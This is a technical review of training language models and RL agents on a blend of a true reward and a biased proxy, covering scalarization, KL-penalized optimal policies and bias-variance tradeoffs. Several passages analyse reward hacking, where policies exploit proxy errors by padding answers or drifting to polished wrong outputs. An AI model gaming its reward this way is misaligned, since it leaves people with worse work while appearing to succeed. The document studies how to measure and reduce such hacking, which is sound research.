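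The spacing is worse when the front has corners. In the example with A, B and C, trying eleven evenly spaced proxy shares α from 0 to 1 gives A twice, a tie between A and B once, B once and C seven times. *SURF* (2026) corrects this kind of bias by adjusting the weights so that repeated training runs spread evenly along the front. It also describes Optimistic Linear Support, a standard method that chooses weights adaptively to build a convex coverage set, much as the Eisner–Severance method searches for breakpoints.

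Adjusting the weight does not give reliable control over the mixtures between two corners. Lu and colleagues point out that almost every weight selects a corner. To get a mixture of B and C, w must be exactly 9/14, and a tiny rounding error would make one of the two policies uniquely optimal. Even the exact weight does not determine which mixture is chosen because, as at any breakpoint, the whole edge of the polytope between B and C is optimal (or a whole face if there are more than two rewards).

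The jumps between corners are a problem for preference-conditioned policies, single networks that take the weights as an input and are meant to adapt their behaviour to them. Such a network has to learn a function that stays constant over a range of weights and then changes abruptly, which Lu and colleagues argue made earlier methods unstable. Their method adds a bonus for varied actions, which rounds off the corners. On four simulated robots, it learned faster than two earlier methods, and its results varied much less between random seeds than those of a continuous-action version of one of them. Too large a bonus reduced final performance.

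Kubo and colleagues avoid the jumps by replacing the weighted sum with a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarization, described below. They prove that, in finite problems, each choice of positive weights then has exactly one optimal pair of returns. This pair changes continuously with the weights, at a bounded rate as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but on eight benchmark tasks their deep-learning version ranked best on average among recent methods at covering the front.

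Weighted sums are still common in newer methods. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many algorithms rely on them even when they appear not to. For example, C-MORL maximises one reward subject to constraints on the others, which the paper's analysis treats as equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

### Chebyshev scalarization

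Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) looks at how far each return falls short of the best possible value for that reward. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 1 on the true reward and v on the proxy, the quantity to minimise is

max(best true return − J_R(π), v × (best proxy return − J_P(π))).

In the example with four policies, the best true return is 10 and the best proxy return is 20. At v = 0.5, the shortfalls are:

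| Policy | True shortfall | 0.5 × proxy shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

So D is the best choice. If mixtures aren't allowed, D is best whenever v is between about 0.29 and 0.91, and each of the other three policies is best over some other range. Qiu and colleagues prove in general that every policy on the Pareto front minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some choice of weights, even if only deterministic policies are allowed.

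The drawback is that the score for a whole episode isn't the sum of the scores for its steps. Roijers and colleagues give an example with two steps and no discounting. The rewards are (0, 3) and then (3, 0), and the target is (3, 3). The total return matches the target, so its shortfall is zero. But if the learner scored each step separately, both steps would have a shortfall, because each misses the target on one reward. Standard methods based on the Bellman update need rewards that add up, so they don't apply directly. The best action may also depend on the rewards the learner has already collected.

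Another difficulty is that the best possible return on each reward is usually unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources, uses an estimate that it updates during training. In its tests on fronts with deep dents, a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarization was the most robust method. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) reports that versions with a fixed shape often make neural network training noisy and unstable. Its method for robots uses a sharper function when the objectives pull the network in similar directions and a smoother one when they conflict.

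### A comparison in two small environments

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared weighted sums with Chebyshev scalarization, using a form of Q-learning that estimates a separate return for each reward. They trained one policy for each combination of weights, varying the weights in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten trials.

The first environment was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are farther away, and each step subtracts one point. The Pareto front has ten solutions, one for each treasure, and dips below the straight line between its two ends. With eleven combinations of weights, the weighted sum found 2 of the 10 solutions and Chebyshev scalarization found 3. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of many undominated returns in a single run, found 9.

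Training on the weighted sum found the nearest treasure, with discounted returns of (1, −1) for treasure and time, and the most valuable one, with (18.61, −8.64), as the theory predicts for a front that sags between its ends. A solution in between had returns of (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that went for the most valuable treasure a third of the time and the nearest one otherwise would average about the same treasure return, with a time return of only about −3.5. But Q-learning normally ends with a deterministic policy, so this mixture wasn't available.

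Although the weighted sum missed eight solutions, it scored well on hypervolume, a common measure of the size of the region that the solutions dominate. Its hypervolume was 777.7, compared with 779.3 for Chebyshev scalarization and 801.8 for the complete front. The two ends of the front account for most of the region, so a high hypervolume is weak evidence that a method can find compromises.

The other environment was Four-Room, where the learner collects three types of shapes and the true front is unknown. Here the weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. It also found more solutions (12 against 9 in Shah and Jeewa's results table, though they give 14 and 11 in the text). Each method had 64 combinations of weights, so many runs must have produced duplicates or nothing useful. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states and actions in this environment.

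The poor results for Chebyshev scalarization are consistent with the proof that it can reach every policy on the front. The proof concerns minimising a whole policy's shortfall, whereas Shah and Jeewa's learner applied the formula to its estimates for individual actions, which they note is not guaranteed to find a Pareto-optimal policy. The comparison covered only two environments and one basic learning algorithm, so it also provides little evidence about large neural networks.

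### What carries over when only the true reward counts

Developers who judge the final policy by R alone want only the end of the front with the highest true return, so they don't need to cover the rest. In a finite problem, a weighted sum reaches that end at any weight below the safe threshold. In Deep Sea Treasure, finding only two solutions would be enough if only treasure mattered, since one of the two has the highest treasure return.

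Whether a policy is on the Pareto front also matters little. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which one action has rewards of (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.8, 0.7). If the first reward is the true one, choosing the dominated action loses no true reward. C, however, is on the Pareto front but has no true return. A guarantee that training will find a Pareto-optimal policy is therefore almost useless to these developers.

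The weighted sum's tendency to select corners can be an advantage. In the example, A stays optimal for the blend until w reaches 0.25. Chebyshev scalarization responds more gradually to its weight, but it has no such safe range if mixtures are allowed. At v = 0.05, it selects a mixture of 25% A and 75% B, which loses 0.75 of true return. Any smaller positive v still loses some true return, because A's true shortfall is zero and shifting slightly toward B always reduces the larger weighted shortfall.

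Sudden switches remain a serious problem above the safe threshold, because no weight reliably produces a true return between B's 9 and C's 0. A developer who finds C's behaviour unacceptable can lower the weight to get B, but can't count on seeing a smaller drop in time to stop when raising the weight gradually.

Unreachable compromises matter mainly when developers have a reason to keep w high, for example because the true reward alone is too sparse to learn from. At w = 0.7, perfect training on the weighted sum selects C, which loses 10 units of true return. D would lose only 4, and the mixture with the same proxy return would lose 2.9. If developers instead maximised true return while requiring a proxy return of at least 9, the mixture would be optimal. But they would have to choose that minimum themselves, and any minimum above 2 would rule out A, the policy with the highest true return.

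All of these problems arise only when the two rewards conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better agent harnesses, the software that lets a language model act as an agent. On one coding benchmark, the front consisted of two undominated harnesses in early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. When one policy is best on both rewards, the front has no gaps and every proxy weight is safe.

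## What changes when the policy is kept close to a reference policy?

The jumps and safe thresholds described so far arise when training maximises only reward. Developers usually also penalise a language model for moving away from a reference policy, often the starting model. With this penalty, the optimal policy changes smoothly as the proxy weight grows. Adding proxy reward can then raise the expected true reward even when training is perfect, which is impossible without the penalty.

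According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold words or emoji. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the most common solution for learned rewards is to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, but that this also limits how much the policy can learn. Practice varies more when a program checks the answers. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some recent methods drop the penalty to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

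### A formula for the optimal policy

Treat a whole response to a prompt as a single choice. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the trained policy π gives. It is 0 if the two policies are identical. If π always gives one response, which the reference policy gives with probability p, it is log(1/p). Training maximises

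(expected value of R + wP) − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((R(y) + wP(y))/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that π_w is the unique optimum. Substituting the formula for π_w into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π, π_w). The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π_w and positive otherwise, so only π_w maximizes the objective.

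Raising a response's blended reward by β multiplies its odds against any other response by e, or about 2.7. The share form (1−α)R + αP with penalty strength β has the same optimum as R + wP with strength β/(1−α). At α = 0.9, the penalty is effectively ten times as strong, so developers who vary α at a fixed β change both the relative weight of the two rewards and the effective strength of the penalty.

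### Smooth changes and no safe threshold

Suppose the three policies from earlier, A (10, 2), B (9, 6) and C (0, 20), are instead three responses that the reference policy gives equally often. Without a penalty, raising w from 0.64 to 0.65 cuts the true return from 9 to 0. With β = 1, the true return falls only from 5.11 to 4.78, because the policy mixes the responses at both weights. With β = 0.01, it falls from 8.84 to nearly 0. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this weak-penalty limit, in which the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest weighted sum, as it would with no penalty.

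However, the penalty also removes the safe threshold. Without the penalty, A remains the best response for any w below 0.25. With the penalty and β = 1, the expected true reward falls from 9.73 at w = 0 to 9.64 at w = 0.1. Adding wP multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(w × their difference in proxy reward/β), which is 1 only if their proxy rewards are equal. Any positive weight therefore changes the policy, unless every response that the reference policy can give has the same proxy reward.

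Like the entropy penalties mentioned earlier, the KL penalty prevents the policy from maximising R exactly, even at w = 0. Friedlander and colleagues show that exact regularization never occurs with entropy, and the KL divergence differs from negative entropy only by a linear term. Suppose one response has all the probability. Moving a small amount ε to a worse response lowers the expected reward by ε times the difference in reward, but it lowers the penalty by roughly βε·log(1/ε), which is larger when ε is small enough.

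In return, the penalty protects against errors on rare responses. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, the best policy for the blend at w = 0.2 always gave the one wrong answer that the proxy overrated. With β = 1, that answer has a probability of 0.03%, and the true return is 0.77. As β shrinks, the probability rises quickly, to 37% at β = 0.1 and about 99.9% at β = 0.05.

### The covariance rule

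In that example, the true return at β = 1 is 0.73 when w = 0, so the proxy actually helped. To see why, consider how the formula responds to a small increase in w. The probability of response y changes at the rate

π_w(y) × (P(y) − average P)/β,

where the average is over the current policy's responses. Multiplying by R(y) and adding up over all responses gives

rate of change of expected true reward = Cov(R, P)/β.

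The covariance is also taken under the current policy π_w, so increasing the proxy weight raises the true reward as long as responses from π_w with above-average proxy reward tend to have above-average true reward too.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive a matching rule in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The rule applies to a method that samples several responses and picks one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the proxy score. When the true reward rises and then falls, the best setting is where the covariance reaches zero.

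With many prompts, the overall rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A proxy that gives high scores on easy problems and low scores on hard ones will correlate with correctness over the whole dataset, but that doesn't help unless it also tends to score right solutions higher than wrong ones to the same problem.

*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) proves a related identity that holds for changes of any size. The gain in true reward equals the covariance, under the starting model, between the true reward and the factor by which each response's probability changes. The paper uses a small set of true scores or rankings to combine several easily obtained proxies into one reward. When this combined reward changes the model only slightly, a more accurate fit to the true reward raises the guaranteed gain, and the gain can be positive even if the fit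 is imperfect.

### An example where the proxy helps and then hurts

Suppose a model can give three solutions to a problem, and β = 1.

| Solution | Reference probability | True reward R | Proxy reward P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong but polished | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and messy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the following results. The expected true reward is simply the probability of the right solution.

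| Proxy weight w | Expected true reward | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence | True reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.65 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.79 | −0.59 |

At first, raising w mainly moves probability away from the messy solution, and part of it goes to the right solution. By w = 5, the messy solution has almost no probability left, and raising w further mostly moves probability from the right solution to the polished one. The covariance is the probability of the right solution times (0.8 − expected proxy reward), so the true reward peaks when the expected proxy reward reaches 0.8, at w ≈ 1.9. At w = 10, the model is right slightly less often than the reference policy.

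The proxy helps here because the penalty limits how far the model can move toward the right solution. The proxy partly agrees with the true reward, so adding some of it has an effect similar to weakening the penalty. Weakening the penalty directly works better. Training on the true reward alone with β = 0.73 gives the same expected true reward as the peak, with a divergence of 0.22 instead of 0.41. In general, training on the true reward alone produces a policy with the highest expected true reward possible at its divergence. So if training is perfect and every response gets a true reward, developers can get more true reward by lowering β and leaving the proxy out.

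### What still falls as the weight grows

The rise in true reward doesn't contradict the earlier monotonicity result, which applies to the quantity that training maximises at w = 0. With a penalty, that quantity is the true reward minus β times the divergence, which is shown in the last column of the table and falls at every step.

The rate of this fall follows from the covariance rule. As w increases, the true reward changes at the rate Cov(R, P)/β, while the penalty changes at the rate Cov(R, P)/β + w·Var(P)/β. Subtracting leaves −w·Var(P)/β. If the variance stays roughly constant between 0 and w, the total loss of penalised true reward is about

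w²·Var(P)/(2β).

In the example, Var(P) is 0.183 at w = 0. For w = 0.5, the approximation gives a loss of 0.023, and the exact loss is 0.021. The approximation is poor at large weights. For w = 5, it gives 2.3, while the exact loss is 0.55. Dandapanthula and colleagues give an exact version, in which the loss is β times the divergence of π_w from the policy for w = 0. They write this divergence as an integral of variances along the path between the two policies.

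Because the loss depends on the square of the weight, halving a small w cuts the loss to about a quarter. Zhao and colleagues find that the loss also depends on the square of the reward error when a learner estimates the reward from data. To get within a small distance ε of the best penalised score, their method needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, whereas earlier analyses required 1/ε². These results are less reassuring for developers who judge the model by true reward alone, because true reward changes in proportion to w when w is small. In the example with A, B and C, it starts falling as soon as w rises above zero.

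### A study of two proxies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (September 2026) uses a set of five possible outputs to compare a proxy that overrates rare outputs with one that overrates a common output.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy with rare errors | Proxy with a common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
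| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The study optimises each proxy alone, with the same kind of penalty, and varies 1/β from 0 to 20. It calculates all results exactly and uses no language model. With the rare-error proxy, the expected true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67 near 1/β = 6, then falls to 0.398 at 1/β = 20. By then, outputs d and e together have 80% of the probability.

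The covariance rule explains why the true reward rises at first with the rare-error proxy but falls from the start with the common-error proxy. Under the reference policy, their covariances with the true reward are about +0.10 and −0.03, respectively.

The common-error proxy is harmful on its own but can help when added to the true reward at a moderate weight. With β = 0.2, the policy trained on the true reward alone has an expected true reward of 0.79. This policy gives output a only about 3% of the time, so the proxy's main error hardly matters, and the proxy's covariance with the true reward is now +0.02. Adding the proxy at w = 1.5 raises the expected true reward to 0.85. At w = 10, output a is common again and the expected true reward falls to 0.63.

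A small covariance at the start can also understate how much true reward is lost later. In a numerical example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, bad outputs make up 1% of the reference policy's outputs and have a true reward of −1, but the proxy scores them at 6. Good outputs score 0 on both. If we blend the two rewards with β = 0.5, the true reward at first falls by only 0.016 per unit of w. Bad outputs make up 5% of the trained policy's outputs at w = 0.3, but 99.6% at w = 1.

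A hundred samples from the policy at w = 0 would probably contain no bad outputs, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. In experiments on clinical notes and on a task that tests sycophancy, Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected an automated judge using expert labels or other ground truth. Reward hacking persisted when they labelled typical outputs of the starting model, but it decreased when they labelled a sample that gave more weight to outputs that further training could make common.

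### How many times the true reward can turn

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that, for a broad class of methods, any bounded true reward changes direction at most once. This claim needs a further condition, because the true reward can change direction twice. Suppose that β = 1 and four responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities close to 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The blend's expected true reward is then 0.03 at w = 0, 0.93 at w = 6.9, 0.35 at w = 11.5 and almost 1 at w = 18.4.

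The true reward is guaranteed to switch between rising and falling at most once if, as a function of the proxy score, it has a single peak or a single dip. Many proxies may roughly meet this condition. For example, quality may improve with length up to a point and then decline. Without such a condition, a developer who sees the true reward fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

Khalaf and colleagues also looked for peaks in the true reward in experiments with small language models, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and stopping at the peak avoided the loss. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was to leave the reference model unchanged.

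### How far a proxy can be trusted

How far the policy can safely move from the reference policy depends partly on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a proxy learned from M comparisons between responses, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy limited to K. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The useful limit on divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by about 2.3.

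In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this relationship fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. The true reward was again the score from a larger model, which may be easier for a proxy to learn than human judgement. Aouad and colleagues optimised the proxy alone, so their limit doesn't directly give a value of w for a blend.

Other cautious training methods similarly trade off agreement against strength of signal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies a method that trains a model to imitate only its successful attempts. If a model starts by choosing equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of training raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The method barely changes the policy because the two actions earn almost the same true reward on average.

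Using a proxy definition of success can give a larger immediate improvement than using the true reward if the proxy's success rate varies more between actions. Russo proves that the ratio of the two improvements is the product of two numbers. The first is the variation in the proxy's success rate between actions, relative to its average, divided by the same quantity for the true reward. The second is the correlation between the advantages that the two rewards assign to the actions. If the proxy has three times the relative variation and the correlation is 0.5, the proxy gives 1.5 times the improvement. If the correlation is negative, the extra variation makes the damage worse.

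## When can a biased proxy beat training on the true reward alone?

With perfect training and no penalty, adding a proxy can't raise the true return. A proxy can help with two common causes of imperfect training. The learner may have too few true rewards to reliably tell good behaviour from bad, or it may have plenty but learn little from them because nearly all are zero. In both cases, the proxy becomes less useful as the learner collects more labels or improves, while the proxy's bias stays the same.

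### Few labels: trading noise for bias

Suppose developers want to know how often a model solves a certain type of problem. They check n solutions and average the verdicts. If each verdict has a standard deviation of σ, the average is unbiased and has a variance of σ²/n. They also have a proxy estimate that rests on so much data that it has practically no noise, but it is off by b. If they give the proxy a share α and the verdicts a share 1−α, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

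α²b² + (1−α)²σ²/n.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives αb² = (1−α)σ²/n, so

best α = σ²/(σ² + nb²), or equivalently best w = σ²/(nb²).

The best proxy weight is therefore inversely proportional to the number of labels. For example, when σ = 0.5 (a model that is right half the time) and b = 0.1, the best share with 25 labels is 0.5 (w = 1), which halves the squared error from 0.01 to 0.005. With 100 labels, the best share is 0.2 (w = 0.25), which cuts the error by only a fifth, from 0.0025 to 0.002.

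Any proxy share below twice the best share beats using the labels alone. A share fixed at 0.5 therefore helps until the best share falls to 0.25, at n = 75 labels. With more labels than that, the developers would do better to ignore the proxy. At 1,000 labels, the fixed share makes the squared error about ten times as large as without the proxy.

### From estimates to choices

A learner uses its estimates to choose between behaviours, so only errors in the estimated reward differences between them matter. A proxy that overrates every behaviour by 0.1 adds no bias to these differences.

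For a single choice between two options, an intermediate weight on the proxy has no advantage. Raising the proxy's share always makes the right choice more likely if the proxy ranks the options correctly, and less likely if it ranks them wrongly. An intermediate weight helps over many choices, because nobody knows in advance which ones the proxy gets wrong.

Suppose the true differences between pairs of options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The proxy's errors in these differences have the same mean and standard deviation, and are independent of the true differences. The learner has n direct measurements of each difference, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula above, with b = 0.1, then gives the weight that picks the better option most often.

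| Labels per choice | Best w | Right choices, labels alone | Right choices, w = 1 | Right choices, best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 85.2% | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 95.0% | 85.1% | 95.1% |

The blend gains about five percentage points when there are few labels. When there are many, the best blend gains almost nothing, and leaving the weight at 1 loses ten points.

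To use the formula, developers need to know b, the proxy's bias. They can compare the proxy with the labels, but the standard error of that comparison is σ/√n, or 0.1 at n = 25. That is as large as the bias, so they have to pool many comparisons to learn how far off the proxy usually is. If the proxy tends to err in one direction, for example by favoring long solutions, they can subtract the average error instead of lowering the weight.

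Learning theory has a matching bound for a classifier trained on two pools of examples, n from the task that matters and m from a related task. If training gives the related pool a share α, the bound on the extra error is, apart from constants,

√d × √((1−α)²/n + α²/m) + αA,

where d measures how flexible the classifier is and A measures how much the two tasks differ. The bias term is now proportional to α and not to α², so even a small share has a noticeable cost. Once n reaches d/A², the best share is exactly zero, however large the related pool is. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, this happens at about 3,130 examples. The squared-error formula never recommends dropping the proxy completely, but the share it recommends soon becomes negligible.

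### HyPeR: using the proxy to reduce noise

*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has only data logged under an older policy. Each record has a context (such as a user), an action (such as a recommended video) and several secondary rewards, such as clicks or viewing time. Only some records include the target reward, such as the user's rating. In this report's terms, the target reward is the true reward R, and the sum of the secondary rewards is the proxy P.

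A simple approach uses only the records with a target reward and multiplies each by 1/p, where p is the chance of observing it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to change the policy (the policy gradient), but a very noisy one. Their method, HyPeR, reduces the noise with two predictions of the target reward. One uses only the context and the action, and the other also uses the secondary rewards. The estimate has three parts:

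1. The first prediction, averaged over the actions that the new policy would take.
2. For every record, the second prediction minus the first.
3. For records with a target reward, the target reward minus the second prediction, multiplied by 1/p.

The last two parts are also multiplied by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the logged action to the old policy's. Each part is then weighted by how strongly a change in the policy's parameters would affect the probability of the action.

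Suppose one user in five rates a video, and the first prediction is 0.4. A user watches to the end, which raises the prediction to 0.7. Ignoring the other multipliers, the second and third parts add up to a correction of 0.3 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.8 if the user then leaves a rating of 1, and 0.3 if the user leaves no rating. Without the viewing data, the correction would be 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 with the rating and 0 without it. If all such users would rate the video 1, both methods give an average correction of 0.6, but HyPeR's corrections vary less.

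Takehi and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased even if both predictions are poor. The proof requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action, that the learner knows p, and that p depends only on the context. They also prove that the variance falls whenever the secondary rewards improve the prediction. The reduction is proportional to (1−p)/p, so it is four times as large at p = 0.2 as at p = 0.5. Up to this point the learner still aims at R alone and uses the secondary rewards only to predict it.

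### Training on the "wrong" weight

HyPeR then adds a second gradient for the secondary rewards, with a fixed share that the developers choose. The goal may also give the secondary rewards some weight, but Takehi and colleagues argue for deliberately training with a different weight from the one in the goal. The secondary rewards are always present, so their gradient is less noisy, and relying on it more can produce a better policy from limited data even though the target is slightly wrong.

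To choose the training weight, they hold out part of the data, train policies at different weights on the rest, and evaluate each policy on the held-out part using the goal's own weight. The smaller training set is noisier, which would make the procedure favour the proxy too much, so they resample it with replacement to the size of the full dataset. The reasoning for this step is loose, because repeated records add no new information. In their synthetic test, though, resampling lowered the shares chosen for the proxy and led to better policies over a range of goals.

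Takehi and colleagues tested HyPeR on synthetic data with ten actions, five secondary rewards and 2,000 records, 20% of which included the target reward. The default goal gave the secondary rewards a share of 0.3 (w = 0.43). When target rewards were rare or the dataset was small, training at that weight gave a higher target reward than training with HyPeR's unbiased estimate for the target reward alone. Even when only the target reward counted, the best training share for the secondary rewards was 0.48 (w = 0.92). The researchers built the target reward partly from the secondary ones, so the proxy was informative by design.

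A more realistic test used KuaiRec, a dataset from a video platform in which 1,411 users watched all 3,317 videos. Because the dataset covers every pairing of user and video, researchers can hide some of the rewards and still know how well any policy would have done. The target reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by the video's length. Of the four secondary rewards, one gave a bonus if this ratio was at least 2, one gave a penalty if it was below 0.5, one favoured newer videos, and one favoured longer videos. The goal again had w = 0.43, and the learner saw 20% of the target rewards. The table converts the average shares to w.

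| Records | Best training weight w | Weight chosen by the tuning procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.58 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 1.43 |
| 2,000 | 1.31 | 1.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 16,000 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The best proxy weight falls steadily toward the goal's weight as the data grow, as the bias-variance formula would suggest. The tuning procedure tracks this decline poorly, setting the weight too low at 500 records and nearly twice as high as the best weight at 16,000. Training at the tuned weight still did better than training at the goal's weight, especially with little data.

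When only the target reward counted, the best share on KuaiRec was 0.57, or w = 1.35. That figure probably overstates what an ordinary proxy can do. Two of the four secondary rewards are cut-offs applied to the target, so they always showed whether the hidden ratio was low, medium or very high. A real platform that failed to record the ratio couldn't compute those two rewards.

Other methods avoid a fixed weight by letting the learner abandon the proxy. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a language model that learns from human preferences and also has access to several existing reward models of unknown quality. Their algorithm compares the policies these reward models lead to with the learner's own policy, trained on the human labels so far, and collects data with the one it estimates is best. If one of the reward models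 is good, the learner loses much less reward early on. But each imperfect reward model leads to a policy with a fixed shortfall, so the learner's own policy eventually overtakes them as it improves with more labels.

### Weak signals: when every attempt gets the same reward

A learner can also have a verdict for every attempt and still learn very little. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average of its group, so if all the solutions to a problem get the same reward, the true reward has no effect on the update. If a model solves a problem with probability p and training samples G solutions, the chance of such a silent group is

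p^G + (1−p)^G.

With p = 0.01 and G = 8, about 92% of groups give no signal, so the learner would need about 13 groups, or 104 solutions, on average to get one that does. At p = 0.001, it would need about 125 groups. Larger groups help, but at p = 0.01, 53% of groups still give no signal even with 64 solutions each. If the model is right half the time, only 0.8% of groups of 8 give no signal, but the problem returns at p = 0.99, when nearly every solution is right.

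A process reward can provide a training signal when the true reward provides none. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.4, so all five are right about 1% of the time. If the proxy is the share of correct steps, all eight solutions in a group get the same score only about 0.02% of the time, so almost every group has a signal. If training then raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.4 to 0.5, the success rate triples to about 3%.

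This works because getting better at individual steps also makes complete solutions more likely. When every answer in a group is wrong, raising the probability of one with a higher proxy score increases true reward only if it also makes correct answers more likely. If the proxy instead rewards confident wording, the groups provide just as much signal about the proxy, but the model gets no closer to solving the problem.

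A small weight w offers little protection here, because GRPO's rescaling cancels w in any group whose samples all get the same true reward. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time (p = 0.01), the proxy alone determines the update in about 92% of groups. Similarly, once the model solves a problem 99% of the time, the proxy mostly determines which correct solutions are favoured, so any bias toward padding has its full effect.

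### Partial success can trap the learner

A proxy that gives credit for partial success can also slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a single prompt with finitely many outputs, assuming that the learner knows the exact gradient. In the simplest version, where raising one output's score has no direct effect on the others, the score that determines an output's probability grows at the rate

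(probability of the output) × (its reward − average reward).

Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and all the others have reward −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre output's score grows about 89 times as fast as the best output's, mainly because the mediocre output is 100 times as likely. Soon the policy produces the mediocre output nearly every time, which brings the average reward close to 0.8. Progress then almost stops, because the best output is even rarer than before and its reward is only 0.2 above average.

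*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre output the lowest possible reward keeps the learner from getting stuck on it. In the example, adding a proxy with w = 1 that gives −1.8 to the mediocre output and 0 to everything else does this. The proxy is wrong about the mediocre output, but the best output still has the highest combined reward at every weight. No true reward is lost, and the learner finds the best output sooner than with the true reward alone.

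The proof shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long, but not that it is usually severe. If the best output initially has probability q, training provably takes time at least of order (1/q)^(14/13) with the trap and at most of order 1/q without it. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ by a factor of about three when q is one in a million, though the actual gap could be much larger.

The same mechanism makes some proxy errors harmful even though they leave the best policy unchanged. If a bad output is common at first and the proxy gives it a middling reward, the learner may get stuck producing it. The strength of this effect depends on how the model represents the outputs. The bad output need not prevent the learner from finding the best one if changes that favour the first also favour the second, but if those changes work against the best output, the learner may never reach it.

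To test the idea on a language model, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. If the first is the proxy and the second is the true reward, they correspond to proxy shares of α = 1 and α = 0. For α between 0 and 1, a response that meets one constraint gets α/2, so lowering α weakens the incentive to meet only one.

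When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. But in some cases where one constraint was much easier, the model learned both quickly with partial credit even though the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the two constraints were about equally likely to be met at first, both rewards tended to work. In earlier work cited by the study, models that almost never succeeded at first did better with partial credit followed by all-or-nothing rewards than with all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

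Partial credit therefore helps most when complete successes are too rare to learn from. It becomes risky when complete successes are frequent enough to learn from but still much rarer than partial ones. A model may move from one situation to the other during training, and a fixed weight doesn't adjust to that change.

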